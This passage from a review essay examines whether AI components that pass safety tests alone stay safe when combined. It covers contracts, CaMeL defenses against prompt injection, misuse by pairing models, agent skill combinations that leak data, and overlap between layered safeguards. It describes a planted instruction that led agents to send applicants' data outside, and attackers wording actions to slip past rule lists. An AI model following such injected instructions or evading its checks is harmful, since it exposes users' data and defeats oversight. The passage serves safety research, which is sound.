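Dwork and Ilvento also show that carefully combining components that look unfair can produce a fair system. Tests of the components alone therefore cannot reliably show whether the system is fair. In Spera's framework, by contrast, an unsafe component makes every group that contains it unsafe.

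### Whether the theorem is too obvious to matter

A sceptic can reply that nobody needed a theorem for this. Cleaners already know that two products that are safe on their own can give off poisonous gas when mixed, and a proof with three capabilities and one rule adds little to that. Spera answers that the simplicity is a strength, because it shows that the failure needs no unusual conditions and that adding components will not remove it. This adequately defends the proof, but it hardly shows that an engineer would learn anything from it.

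A better answer is that people who would agree with the theorem still treat the certification of parts as evidence that the whole is safe. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker aircraft, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8 airliner. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Commercial pressure and missing information also played a part, so the case isn't a pure example. The paper also quotes the researcher Madeleine Elish, who argues that the main causes of the Air France flight 447 crash lay in the interaction between the autopilot and the crew, and that "there are no certifications that cover this". The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way covered by its certification, so the pilots were blamed.

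*Unsafe at any AUC* argues that the same substitution happens in AI, where companies treat benchmark scores as safety and a model's certificate replaces oversight of the system around it. *The AI Safety Paradox*, an essay by an engineer at the Collective Intelligence Project, describes how this might happen. A company shows its chatbot refusing to write malicious code, and developers who build on the chatbot take that as permission to leave out their own security controls. The essay doesn't count how many developers do this. It compares the model to a bank teller who follows every protocol and still completes one step of a fraud. Banks expect this, so they watch for unusual patterns across many transactions instead of relying on each teller to recognise the fraud.

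The criticism fits some companies better than others. OpenAI tests its image product from the prompt to the finished picture, so it does not rely on certificates for the parts. The problem is worse when the parts come from different companies, as in the children's pipeline, because the person who combines them may have a certificate for every part but no test result for the finished video.

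## The case for joining components under explicit guarantees

A component's certificate usually reports how the component did on its own test, but seldom states what it requires from the components it connects to. Defenders of the third position accept Spera's theorem that two safe components can be unsafe together, but they argue that engineers can still join components safely if each guarantee states its assumptions about the component's input.

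### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers call an assumption and the guarantee that depends on it a contract. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that handles refunds. Its contract assumes a separate service supplies valid authorisation information, and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service sends the wrong limit, the agent may pay out far too much without breaking its contract.

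Suppose one component feeds another. Write *A₁* for what the first assumes and *G₁* for what it guarantees, and *A₂* and *G₂* for the second. Someone has to establish three things:

1. Whenever *A₁* holds, the first component's output satisfies *G₁*.
2. Whenever *A₂* holds, the second component's output satisfies *G₂*.
3. Anything that satisfies *G₁* also satisfies *A₂*.

If *A₁* holds, then *G₁* follows from the first line, *A₂* from the third and *G₂* from the second. The pair therefore has its own contract, which assumes *A₁* and guarantees *G₂*. Each supplier can establish its own line without knowing who the other is. Only the third line concerns the join, and checking it means comparing *G₁* with *A₂*, without running either component.

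In the children's video, suppose the image model's contract assumes that the script names everything a character drinks, and guarantees that the picture shows no other drink or bottle. A text model that guarantees "no violent words" could meet its guarantee and still violate that assumption in the third line, because "pour a glass of the blue one" contains no violent words but doesn't name the drink. The maker could find this mismatch before generating any videos.

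The same reasoning extends to longer chains. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) joins two modules, checks the conditions at the join, and then treats the result as a single module whose guarantees take the same form as any other module's. If a condition changes, such as a payment provider's access policy, engineers can trace which proofs depend on it. Joining modules this way would also greatly reduce the number of checks needed. If all the models of each kind met a common contract, 20 component checks and a few checks of the joins would cover all 625 pipelines that the maker of the children's videos could build.

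Loops need more care. If two components each promise to work correctly provided the other does, both can fail without either breaking its promise.

### A property that adds up

Some properties have an exact rule for how they combine when components are joined. The best known is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork helped devise. Suppose a hospital adds random noise to statistics about its patients before publishing them. The privacy loss is at most ε if adding or removing one patient's record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε. For ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.105, so the result reveals very little about whether a particular patient is in the data.

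Now the hospital publishes a result *a* with loss ε₁ and then, with fresh noise, a result *b* with loss ε₂. Let *D* be the data with one patient's record and *D′* the data without it:

$$\Pr[a,b \mid D] = \Pr[a \mid D]\,\Pr[b \mid D,a] \le e^{\varepsilon_1}\Pr[a \mid D']\; e^{\varepsilon_2}\Pr[b \mid D',a] = e^{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}\Pr[a,b \mid D']$$

The total privacy loss from the two releases is at most ε₁ + ε₂. If ε₁ is 0.1 and ε₂ is 0.2, the total is at most 0.3, even if the hospital chose the second statistic after seeing the first. The hospital can therefore set a limit on total privacy loss and stop publishing when its releases reach that limit.

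Harm scores do not combine this way. The script and the picture each score zero for harm, but the video made from them contains instructions for a child to drink window cleaner. A better formula would not help, because a harmless script and a harmless picture that suits it also score zero each, so the two scores alone cannot distinguish the two videos. Differential privacy composes because its definition limits what *any* observer can learn from a result, including an observer who holds other results. A guarantee for a script would likewise have to limit the harm the script can cause when combined with any picture.

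### Guarantees about where information came from

AI agents are language models that use tools such as email and databases. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read, which security researchers call prompt injection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL, a design that limits the damage. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may use and when. A second model reads the untrusted material but has no access to the tools. A malicious web page can therefore distort a summary but cannot add a step to the program.

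This guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and showed how that assumption can fail. A user asked the first agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. When the first agent got the applications from a database agent, it also got an instruction, planted there by the researchers, to send the data to an outside email address. Both agents followed their programs, but the first agent then pasted the summary into its request to a notification agent, which trusted the whole request and emailed the applicants' details to the outside address. The first agent had not guaranteed that its requests were free of outside text, so *G₁* did not imply *A₂*.

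Their repair, multi-CaMeL, adds the missing guarantee. Agents send each other instructions separately from data, and the software that runs their programs rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The researchers tried 949 attacks on each of five language models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Securing each agent separately prevented nearly all the successful attacks in this test, which gives some support to checking components separately, but every attack that still succeeded exploited the missing guarantee between agents.

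The protection reduces the number of tasks agents complete. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because an agent had to finalize its program before seeing any data and could not add a step that the data showed was needed. With GPT-5.5, no attack succeeded even without CaMeL, so in these tests CaMeL lowered that model's success rate without making it more secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5.

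CaMeL is a form of information-flow control, in which software gives data labels such as "private" or "untrusted", and anything made from that data inherits the strictest label among its sources. *CONTINUITY* (2026) combines this kind of tracking with contracts for each security control, because an email address taken from an untrusted invoice can pass through several controls, each reasonable on its own.

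Labels tend to spread until they block harmless work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that an agent may have good reason to follow outside documentation or release selected private information, and that cautious rules can prevent both. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread through networks of agents. Labels spread further when messages went through a central agent than when agents were connected directly, and giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents helped limit the spread. No layout stopped it altogether. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to remove labels, but somebody has to judge each removal correctly. The simulation counted tool calls that carried a sensitive label, as a stand-in for lost work, and did not run real tasks.

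*APPA* (2026) looks for a permitted way to continue when a label blocks an action, instead of abandoning the task. It kept 64.2% to 91% of useful function, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. That is a good result but weaker evidence than a proof, because if one attack in a thousand succeeded, 1,320 independent runs would still show no successes about 27% of the time.

### Tools for checking the joined system

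Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes a "Composable Assurance Framework" in which software carries safety claims from the components to the whole system. Each claim records a property, its measured value, the test conditions and a digital fingerprint of the exact file tested. Rules then calculate new claims as developers combine the components.

Zhao's worked example is a chatbot that answers questions from a store of documents. The store holds 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95, and the developers add 2,000 from a less reliable source with an accuracy of 0.80. The rule takes a weighted average:

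$$\frac{0.95 \times 8000 + 0.80 \times 2000}{10000} = 0.92$$

This is correct for the store, but if most users ask about the new documents, 0.80 is a better guide to the answers they will get. Later in the example, the chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 5%, probably because users have moved on to topics that the store covers badly. The software alerts the engineers when the rate passes 3% and restores the previous version when it passes 4%, so here it does both. The framework responds as intended, but the calculated 0.92 did not predict the rise. The evidence comes from fact-checking a sample of 1,000 live answers, which is a test of the whole system.

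Zhao also stipulates the rules instead of proving them, and a reasonable-looking rule can be wrong. For a group of models that vote, Zhao suggests the score of the weakest member as a conservative estimate. Suppose three models are each right in 60% of cases. All three are right in 40% of cases, and exactly one is right in the other 60%, each equally often. The majority is then right in only 40% of cases, which is below the rule's estimate of 60%.

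Spera offers a test that does have a proof. An engineer lists every minimal unsafe set in advance, then pools the capabilities of a proposed group of components and looks for any listed set inside the pool. The group is unsafe exactly when the pool contains one. For the travel assistant that must not book flights, the list has five entries:

- flight booking itself
- the request reader and the customer's profile
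- the request reader and price comparison
- price comparison and the visa check
- the profile, the flight search, the hotel search and the visa check

Each lookup is quick if the list is short. But if a forbidden outcome needs 20 ingredients, and each ingredient can come from either of two capabilities, those 40 capabilities produce at least 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 minimal unsafe sets. Spera would compute the list once, before anyone uses the system. This seems unnecessary for a single pipeline, since computing the closure of the pooled capabilities gives the same answer quickly. The list is more useful for showing which combination to break up.

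Spera's test needs somebody to supply the rules. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that automatically works out many of the connections between agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for particular tasks. In one example, a backup skill copies passwords and keys into a shared folder, and a debugging skill by another author uploads recent files from that folder to a public website. The scanner maps which skills read what others write, then looks for dangerous paths, such as one from private data to the internet.

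On a benchmark of 1,325 sets of skills, the scanner flagged 665 of the 668 risky sets and 9 of the 657 harmless ones. A language model that simply read each set flagged 657 risky sets but also 362 harmless ones, so the scanner's main advantage was fewer false alarms.

Much of that performance depends on a language model's judgement. On a subset of the benchmark, the scanner's fixed rules caught only 54.7% of the risky sets but raised no false alarms. With a language model proposing further connections and checking the results, the scanner caught 95.4%, and false alarms rose to 2.4%. The fixed rules also missed one of the two unsafe combinations that the scanner found among public skills. In that combination, a skill that reads past conversations could pass an instruction hidden in one of them to a skill that sends Slack messages, although the two skills share no files and neither calls the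 other.

*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) checks probabilities while a system is running. In one example, four models each estimate the chance that a particular sector will produce the largest stock-market launch by a US AI start-up in 2026. The four sectors cover every possibility, so the estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.50. Someone who used those estimates as prices and bought a bet on each sector that pays $1 if it wins would spend $2.50 and collect $1. The repair subtracts an equal share of the excess, 1.50 ÷ 4 = 0.375, from each estimate, with an adjustment if any would fall below zero.

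Kotawala proves that when each component answers its own share of the questions, consistent components guarantee a consistent whole only if no constraint links one component's answers to another's. In tests on 1,876 combinations of models and questions, the joined answers were inconsistent in 33% to 94% of cases, depending on the kind of link. Stronger models made smaller errors on questions like the stock-market one, but their answers were still inconsistent 97.8% of the time. The repair removed the inconsistency every time, apart from rounding error. However, the program needs an explicit list of the links, and the repaired numbers are not necessarily true.

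### Guarantees for the children's video

Engineers can write down a guarantee such as "no image of a cleaning product beside a drinking instruction". The text model labels every line that tells someone to drink, and an image recogniser lists the objects in every picture. The program that assembles the video guarantees that each line plays over its own picture, so deleting one picture cannot shift the rest of the script. A short program then rejects any scene that has both a drinking label and an object from a list of household products. The window-cleaner scene fails this check even though its script and picture each passed their own filter.

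The final rule is exact, but the labels it relies on can be wrong. "Pour a glass of the blue one" doesn't contain the word "drink", and a recogniser may fail to identify a cartoon bottle of window cleaner. Suppose that, among dangerous scenes, the label is missing in 1% and the object list omits the product in 2%. Then at most 3% get through, whether or not the two errors are related. The rates add because the check needs both descriptions to be right, whereas the miss rates of independent filters multiply because only one filter has to catch the harm.

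The maker could also make three promises that have clear tests: that the voice reads only words from the approved script, that no picture flashes more than three times a second, and that nothing goes live before the last classifier has scanned it.

The text model cannot guarantee "nothing distressing to a child" without access to the pictures and music, and the image model cannot guarantee it without access to the story. A crying kitten may upset one child and not another, and the next scene may bring its owner home. The maker could substitute a narrower promise, such as "no character laughs while an animal cries". That would block a cartoon in which other animals laugh at the crying kitten, but not one in which they silently walk away. A broader rule, "no animal cries", would block most stories about lost pets.

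### Harms that nobody listed

The main objection to this approach is that it covers only harms someone thought to list. Spera's test needs a list of forbidden outcomes, Kotawala's repair needs the links between answers, and the drinking rule needs the household products. If the list is incomplete, engineers can prove that every contract holds and still have an unsafe pipeline, much as the Mars Polar Lander's software met its requirements and still shut off the engines.

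Defenders can reply that some guarantees don't depend on a list of harms. Multi-CaMeL prevents any text from a tool from becoming an instruction, without having to recognise which instructions are malicious, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes a single rule about how information may flow, which applies everywhere, from policies that people write separately for each tool, which protect only as well as they are correct and complete.

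This is a good reply when the harm depends on where information came from or who can see it, but it is harder to apply when the harm depends on what a scene means to a four-year-old. The nearest equivalent would be to list what is allowed and block everything else. With 200 approved lines and 200 approved pictures, there are 40,000 possible pairs, which one person could review in about 111 hours at ten seconds each. No unreviewed pair could then reach a child, but the order of the scenes could still cause harm, and a channel that publishes 50 videos a day would soon repeat itself.

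Zhao would require a human expert's signed approval, as well as the automated checks, for qualities that are hard to measure. An expert would probably stop the kitten cartoon, but only after watching the finished video, and somebody would have to watch 50 finished videos a day.

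## How often harmless components combine into harm

Whether somebody needs to watch 50 finished videos a day depends partly on how often harmless components produce a harmful video. Spera's theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. Researchers have since measured how often an attacker succeeds with two models, how many pairs of components could do harm together, and how often an agent does harm in a staged trial. None of these measurements gives the share of ordinary uses that end in harm, which is what the disputed claim is about.

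### One attacker with two models

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) studies deliberate misuse. Jones and colleagues call a model safe with respect to a harmful task if it fails to accomplish that task alone. A leading model may fail because it refuses, and a weaker one because it agrees to help but does the job badly. They chose this definition because developers test models in roughly this way before release. They rejected a definition that requires a model to always refuse to produce harmful output, because it would make a simple spell-checker unsafe.

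In the main experiment, the attacker wanted working program code that contained a deliberate security flaw. The 300 tasks combined each of 100 programming problems with three possible flaws. When the attacker asked for the flawed code directly, Claude 3 Opus never produced it and Llama 2 70B produced it in 2.0% of cases. Using the two models together, the attacker succeeded in 42.7% of cases.

In this comparison, the attacker also divided the work into steps, so the gain may not have come from the second model. Dividing the work might help even with one model, since each step may be easier or look more innocent than the whole. Jones and colleagues therefore ran another baseline in which a single model did every step. Llama 2 70B reached only 3.3% and Claude 3 Opus stayed at zero, so nearly all of the gain came from using two models.

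| Weaker model | One direct request | Same model for every step | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

The well-known 43% result is the largest jump in the experiment. Mixtral gained only six points, and it was hardly safe to begin with, since it succeeded alone in a quarter of cases. In a separate experiment on hacking scripts, it matters more to compare the combination with a single model doing every step itself. Claude 3 Haiku's success rate rose from 3.8% to 13.1% with help from Opus, but it reached 10.8% when Haiku did every step, so most of the gain did not come from combining models.

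Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming problems and GPT-4 graded the answers, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But a careless grader would have to favour the combined answers heavily to turn 3% into 43%. Jones and colleagues also ran an experiment on explicit images, which they graded themselves in shuffled order, without knowing which model had made each one. For images of people in unrealistic settings, each model alone succeeded in at most 2% of cases, while the pair succeeded in 30%.

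The experiment shows that an attacker can sometimes complete a task that no single model will complete. It is less relevant to the children's videos, because the weaker model would attempt the harmful part and lacked only the skill, whereas nobody in the window-cleaner example wants a child to drink anything dangerous.

### Stronger models since 2024

Jones and colleagues expected this kind of misuse to grow as both the weaker and the stronger models improved. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports a later test on biology questions, in which four large open-weight models worked with either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5. The gains were generally more modest than for a small open-weight model. Qwen3-235B scored 0.73 both alone and with GPT-5. Llama 3.1 405B gained the most, from 0.34 alone to 0.81 with Gemini 2.5, but its score alone was low partly because it refused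 to answer.

A smaller gain from combining models can mean that one of them was already unsafe alone. Qwen3-235B gained nothing from GPT-5 because it could already answer most of the questions. It was therefore largely unsafe alone by Jones and colleagues' definition, and an ordinary component test would have shown that. As open-weight models improve, the problem may shift from combinations back to single models.

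### Pairs of agent skills

Agent skills are closer to an ordinary pipeline, because a single agent can use installed skills written by different people. For *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. They recorded which of eight capabilities each skill had, such as reading files or sending data over the internet, and listed ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. One of these is reading files and sending data, because an agent that can do both could leak private documents.

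Of the 1,520 skills, 869 each contained a forbidden combination by itself. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs. In 22.25% of those pairs, the two skills together had a forbidden combination that neither had alone.

Most of these warnings were false. The scanner looked for patterns in code and documentation, so a phrase like "no API keys needed" could count as evidence that a skill handles keys. Wang and colleagues took a sample of 200 warnings, collected verdicts from two language models, and had a person make the final decision on each. After weighting for how common each combination was, they estimated that 18.2% of the warnings were valid. If the same share holds for pairs, the proportion of risky pairs is

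$$0.2225 \times 0.182 \approx 0.0405$$

or about 4%. One pair can trigger several warnings, which makes this estimate uncertain. If every valid warning belonged to a different pair, the proportion would be 6.78%, and if valid warnings cluster in the same pairs, it could be below 4%. The sampling error is also large, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 27.4% for the share of valid warnings. The same person made all the final decisions after seeing the models' verdicts, which may have influenced them.

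Even at a rate of 4%, someone with many skills can expect some risky pairs. Ten skills form 45 pairs, so ten chosen at random from the 651 would include about 1.8 risky pairs on average. But "risky" here means only that both capabilities are real and that harm is plausible. Such a pair can also be necessary for ordinary work, since an agent has to read files and send data to email a report.

In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often harm follows by running pairs of unmodified public skills, about 98% of which had passed security vetting. They found that a harmless request led to harm in 3.1% of random pairs and 17.0% of pairs chosen for their complementary abilities.

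In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) built 150 cases in which one skill could only find things, such as files or devices, and another could act on them. They counted a trial as harmful only if the agent used the acting skill on the same target that the finding skill had found. The harm rate was 0% with only the finding skill and 1.4% with only the acting skill. When the agent had both skills and a neutrally worded task, the rate averaged 33.6% across nine models.

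That average depends heavily on which models the researchers chose:

| Model | Acting skill only | Both skills, neutral task |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5% | 91.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5 | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% |

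For the two Claude models, adding the finding skill did not increase harm. GPT-5.5 did harm about eleven times as often as GPT-5.4, so a newer model is not always safer. The same pair of skills could be nearly harmless with one model and dangerous with another, and reviewers who vet skills for a registry can't know which model will use them.

Xie and colleagues ran two other tests. In one, a review skill endorsed a harmful piece of software before the agent decided whether to install it. Across five models, the endorsement raised the installation rate from 1.1% to 83.9%. This is a doubtful example of harmless components combining into harm, because the software was harmful from the start and the review skill failed at its only task by recommending it.

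In the other test, agents had to decide whether to approve risky requests, and some of them first received advice that stopped short of giving permission. Risky approvals rose from 15.7% with unrelated context to 34.0% with the advice. This is a better example of harmless components combining into harm, because the advice could be reasonable and the harm came from an agent treating it as authorisation. However, the approval rate with unrelated context was already nearly half the rate with the advice.

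All these trials took place in mock environments, and the finding-and-acting cases included a harmful path by design. The 33.6% is how often agents took that path. To get a rate for ordinary work, one would have to multiply it by how often such paths come up, which the benchmark was not designed to measure.

### Harm that comes from the request

Wang and colleagues also tested whether agents would act on a risky pair of skills. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 two skills that together let it download and run a program from an outside address, then directly asked it to do so. It issued at least the download command in all 39 trials.

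A control experiment suggests that the pair of skills was not to blame. The researchers gave the same request to six models from other companies and changed only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 of 18 with the suspect pair. The request and the model's willingness seem to explain the result, since the suspect pair did not increase compliance. The control did not include Haiku, and it recorded whether models agreed to the request in their answers, not what they did with real tools.

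Harmless skills can still help someone who already intends harm. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to agents built on five fairly small models. On average, the agents took an unsafe action in 43.1% of runs without skills, 43.4% with randomly chosen harmless skills, and 53.4% with harmless skills that suited the task. The suitable skills also raised success on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points, the same as the rise in unsafe actions, so they seem to have made the agents better at following procedures in general.

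Attributing the full 53.4% to the skills would greatly overstate their effect, since most of those unsafe actions would have happened anyway. In a paired comparison, adding skills made 50 of 151 safe runs unsafe and 11 of 165 unsafe runs safe. Counting only completed harms would understate the effect, because in 24 of the 50 runs that became unsafe, the agent took an unsafe action without finishing the harmful task.

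### Spera's count of joint preconditions

Spera examined 900 sequences of tool calls from two public collections, ToolBench and TaskBench, and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several preconditions at once (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). TaskBench records which steps depend on which others, but for ToolBench, Spera inferred the dependencies with an automatic rule. Two people labelled a tenth of the sequences by hand and mostly agreed with each other, but this doesn't prove that the rule was right about the rest.

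This figure measures how often components could combine into harm. In the other 57.4% of sequences, they could not, and a joint precondition matters only if it leads to something forbidden. One component might also supply all the preconditions, in which case testing that component could reveal the harm.

Spera's count found joint preconditions in 42.6% of the sequences. If one in 10,000 of those sequences ended in harm, the overall rate would be about 43 in a million, and if one in ten did, it would be 4.3%. The count is consistent with either rate, and Spera acknowledges that it does not show that any safety incident occurred in a working product. The sequences also come from collections of tasks that use several tools, so joint preconditions are probably less common in everyday use, where many requests need one tool or none. Spera planned to repeat the count on two more collections, but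 the paper lists those results as pending.

### Failures that need more than one agent

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, review 197 works on the security of systems in which several AI agents interact. They warn that a failure in such a system may have little to do with the interaction, because a single agent might fail in the same way. Interaction might also make an existing failure more likely or more serious. Other failures might appear only when agents are combined, and some, such as collusion, are by definition impossible for one agent.

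Researchers can tell these apart by removing the interaction and checking whether the failure remains. Jones and colleagues did this by having one model perform every step, and Wang and colleagues did it by removing the skills. Both controls changed how the results should be interpreted.

Most security evaluations of multi-agent systems don't run the comparison needed to tell whether combining the agents caused the failure. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works whose main contribution was to evaluate security. Of these, 21 studied failures that a single agent might also have, but only six of the 21 ran a single agent for comparison. In 36 works, at least some of the effects had no meaningful single-agent version, so the right test was to keep the same agents and change how they were connected, which only 12 did. The two groups overlap because one work can study several kinds of failure.

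We therefore can't tell from the review how many reported failures require more than one agent. Where comparisons are missing, we don't know whether the failures would have happened anyway. Yang and colleagues note that interaction can also reduce risk in some systems, so a complete count would have to include harms that a second agent prevented. They also caution that a failure in a benchmark isn't necessarily common in deployed systems.

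### Misuse, accidents and the missing data

An attacker can choose a combination that works and reuse it, so one dangerous pair among 211,575 may be enough for deliberate misuse. The 42.7% that Jones and colleagues measured shows how much an attacker could gain.

Accidents are rarer per use because a dangerous combination has to turn up by chance in a task that triggers it, but they can still happen regularly across a large platform. Suppose a channel publishes 50 videos a day with 40 scenes each, or 730,000 scenes a year. If one scene in a million combines a harmless line and a harmless picture into something dangerous, the channel would publish less than one such scene a year on average. A platform with a thousand similar channels would carry about 730.

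Current evidence on misuse is strong enough to reject the claim that safe models are always safe in combination. The skill experiments make it plausible that accidental harm happens often enough to matter when an agent has broad access to files and networks, at least with some models. They give no reason to expect a similar rate for scripts and pictures, where there is nothing like a list of capabilities and no agent takes actions.

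To measure how often harmless components combine into harm by accident, researchers would need a random sample of finished results from ordinary use, along with the pieces that went into each. The sample would have to exclude hostile prompts and pairs chosen because they are dangerous. One group of reviewers could judge each piece alone while another judged only the finished results. If a result was harmful but all its pieces had passed, the combination might be the cause. The researchers could then replace one component's contribution with something neutral and see whether the harm disappeared. For agents, they would also need to know which skills the same person has installed, which can't be determined from each skill's download count.

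The sample would have to be large. If reviewers find no harm in *n* independent results, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 results, all harmless, or 500 hours of viewing if each is a one-minute video. For one in a million, it would take 50,000 hours.

Spera proposes a cheaper study that would count how often an automatic check raises an alarm before an agent in a working system acts. Unlike the benchmarks, this study would cover ordinary traffic. Someone would still have to investigate the alarms, since about four in five of the scanner warnings that Wang and colleagues audited were false. The count would also miss harms that raised no alarm.

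## Whether stacked checks miss the same things

Harmful combinations would matter less if several checks examined each result and each caught what the others missed. Multiplying the checks' miss rates to estimate how often they all miss a problem assumes that they fail independently. Researchers have tested this assumption on checks for AI agents, safeguards around chatbots and panels of AI judges, and software engineers tested it on ordinary programs in the 1980s.

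To measure overlap, testers run two checks on the same harmful cases and record a 1 for each miss and a 0 for each catch. The correlation between the two columns of figures is the ρ in the earlier formula for the joint miss rate. These studies call it φ (phi). If the checks have miss rates *p₁* and *p₂*, rearranging that formula gives

$$\varphi = \frac{\text{joint miss rate} - p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

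This holds for any two checks run on the same cases, whatever makes them overlap.

A low φ can be misleading when one check is much better than the other. Suppose one check misses 2% of harmful cases and the other misses 20%, including all of that 2%. The second check then adds nothing, but φ is only about 0.29 because the two disagree on the 18% of cases that only the second misses.

### A rule list and four judges

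*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* measures this overlap for checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. The test set has 1,119 written descriptions of actions, of which 560 are labeled "block". One check is a list of 174 text patterns. The other four are general-purpose models used as judges: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus).

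The rule list missed 13.4% of the 560 harmful actions and Opus missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, about 1.4%, or eight actions, would get past both. Seven did, or 1.3%. Haiku also missed 10.5%, so if its misses were independent of Opus's, about 1.1%, or six actions, would get past both. But 29 did, or 5.2%. By the formula above, φ is about −0.02 for the rule list and Opus, and 0.43 for Haiku and Opus.

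The paper also converts each result into a number of "equivalent layers". If *n* independent checks each miss a share *g* of harmful cases, their joint miss rate is *gⁿ*. Solving for *n* gives ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*). When the checks have different miss rates, *g* is their geometric mean, which for two checks is the square root of the product. For the rule list and Opus:

$$\frac{\ln 0.0125}{\ln\sqrt{0.134\times 0.105}} = \frac{-4.38}{-2.13} \approx 2.06$$

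For Haiku and Opus:

$$\frac{\ln 0.0518}{\ln 0.105} = \frac{-2.96}{-2.25} \approx 1.32$$

The rule list and a judge were therefore worth about two independent checks, while the two judges were worth about one and a third. The pattern held for other pairs, with the rule list and any one judge worth 1.80 to 2.13 checks and any two judges worth 1.21 to 1.57. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. A DeepSeek judge, tested on part of the set, was paired with each of the other four judges, and those pairs were worth 1.31 to 1.43 checks.

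The pattern was also more stable than the miss rates. A repeat of the test used other versions of two of the Claude models. Sonnet missed 21 harmful actions instead of 95, but the misses of pairs of judges still overlapped more than the rule list's misses did with a judge's.

The result for the rule list is uncertain because it rests on very few shared misses. For example, only two actions got past both the rule list and GPT-5.5, so the data fit anything from a tendency to miss different actions to a strong tendency to miss the same ones. A statistical test planned before the final data collection could not confirm that the rule list and the judges miss actions independently.

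The rule list also had an advantage on most of the test set because its developers had used many of these actions to improve it. It missed 52.9% of 87 harmful actions involving subjects its rules did not cover, such as cloud services. Even if a check with that miss rate fails independently of its partner, it lets through about half of what the partner misses. Every check missed most of the 558 risky commands collected by another research team, and the overlap between the rule list's misses and the judges' misses was about midway between the level expected from independence and the maximum possible.

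### What a check adds to the others

Developers usually report how well a check works alone, but that is a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks. The three Claude judges together let through 26 of the 560 harmful actions. The table shows how many of those 26 each possible fourth check would have stopped.

| Fourth check | Miss rate alone | Caught, of the 26 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.4% | 21 |
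| Rule list | 13.4% | 22 |
| Rule list with extra rules for cloud services | 10.0% | 22 |
| Cruder list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 |

GPT-5.5 looked almost ten times as good as the rule list when each worked alone, but it added slightly less to the group. The extra cloud rules improved the rule list's results when it worked alone but added nothing to the group, because the judges already caught the same actions. Working differently from the other checks isn't enough either, because a check that misses as much as the cruder list did can add very little.

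GPT-5.5's figures also depend on how human reviews are counted. A check could allow an action, block it, or send it to a person for review, and GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to review. The table counts those as catches. If they count as misses, GPT-5.5's miss rate when used alone rises from 1.4% to 9.8%, and it adds 13 catches to the Claude judges instead of 21. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* lists five conclusions that changed with this choice, and counting a review as a catch always favoured the judge that sent the most actions to review.

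Which count is right depends on whether somebody reviews the action before it happens. The study had no human reviewers, so it reports both.

The actions in this study were all written in advance, so nobody was adapting them to the checks. An attacker who knows the rules can word an action so that none of them matches, which leaves only the judge to stop it. The 1.3% joint miss rate therefore gives no assurance against someone trying to get past both checks.

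### Overlap when someone is attacking

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports measurements with an adversary that does adapt. An automated search tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests from a small open-weight chatbot behind seven safeguards, including a model that classifies prompts and answers. The paper separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Can the attacker get the same *requests* past two safeguards, using a different prompt for each?
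- Does the same *prompt* get past both safeguards?
- How often does an attack on all the safeguards together succeed?

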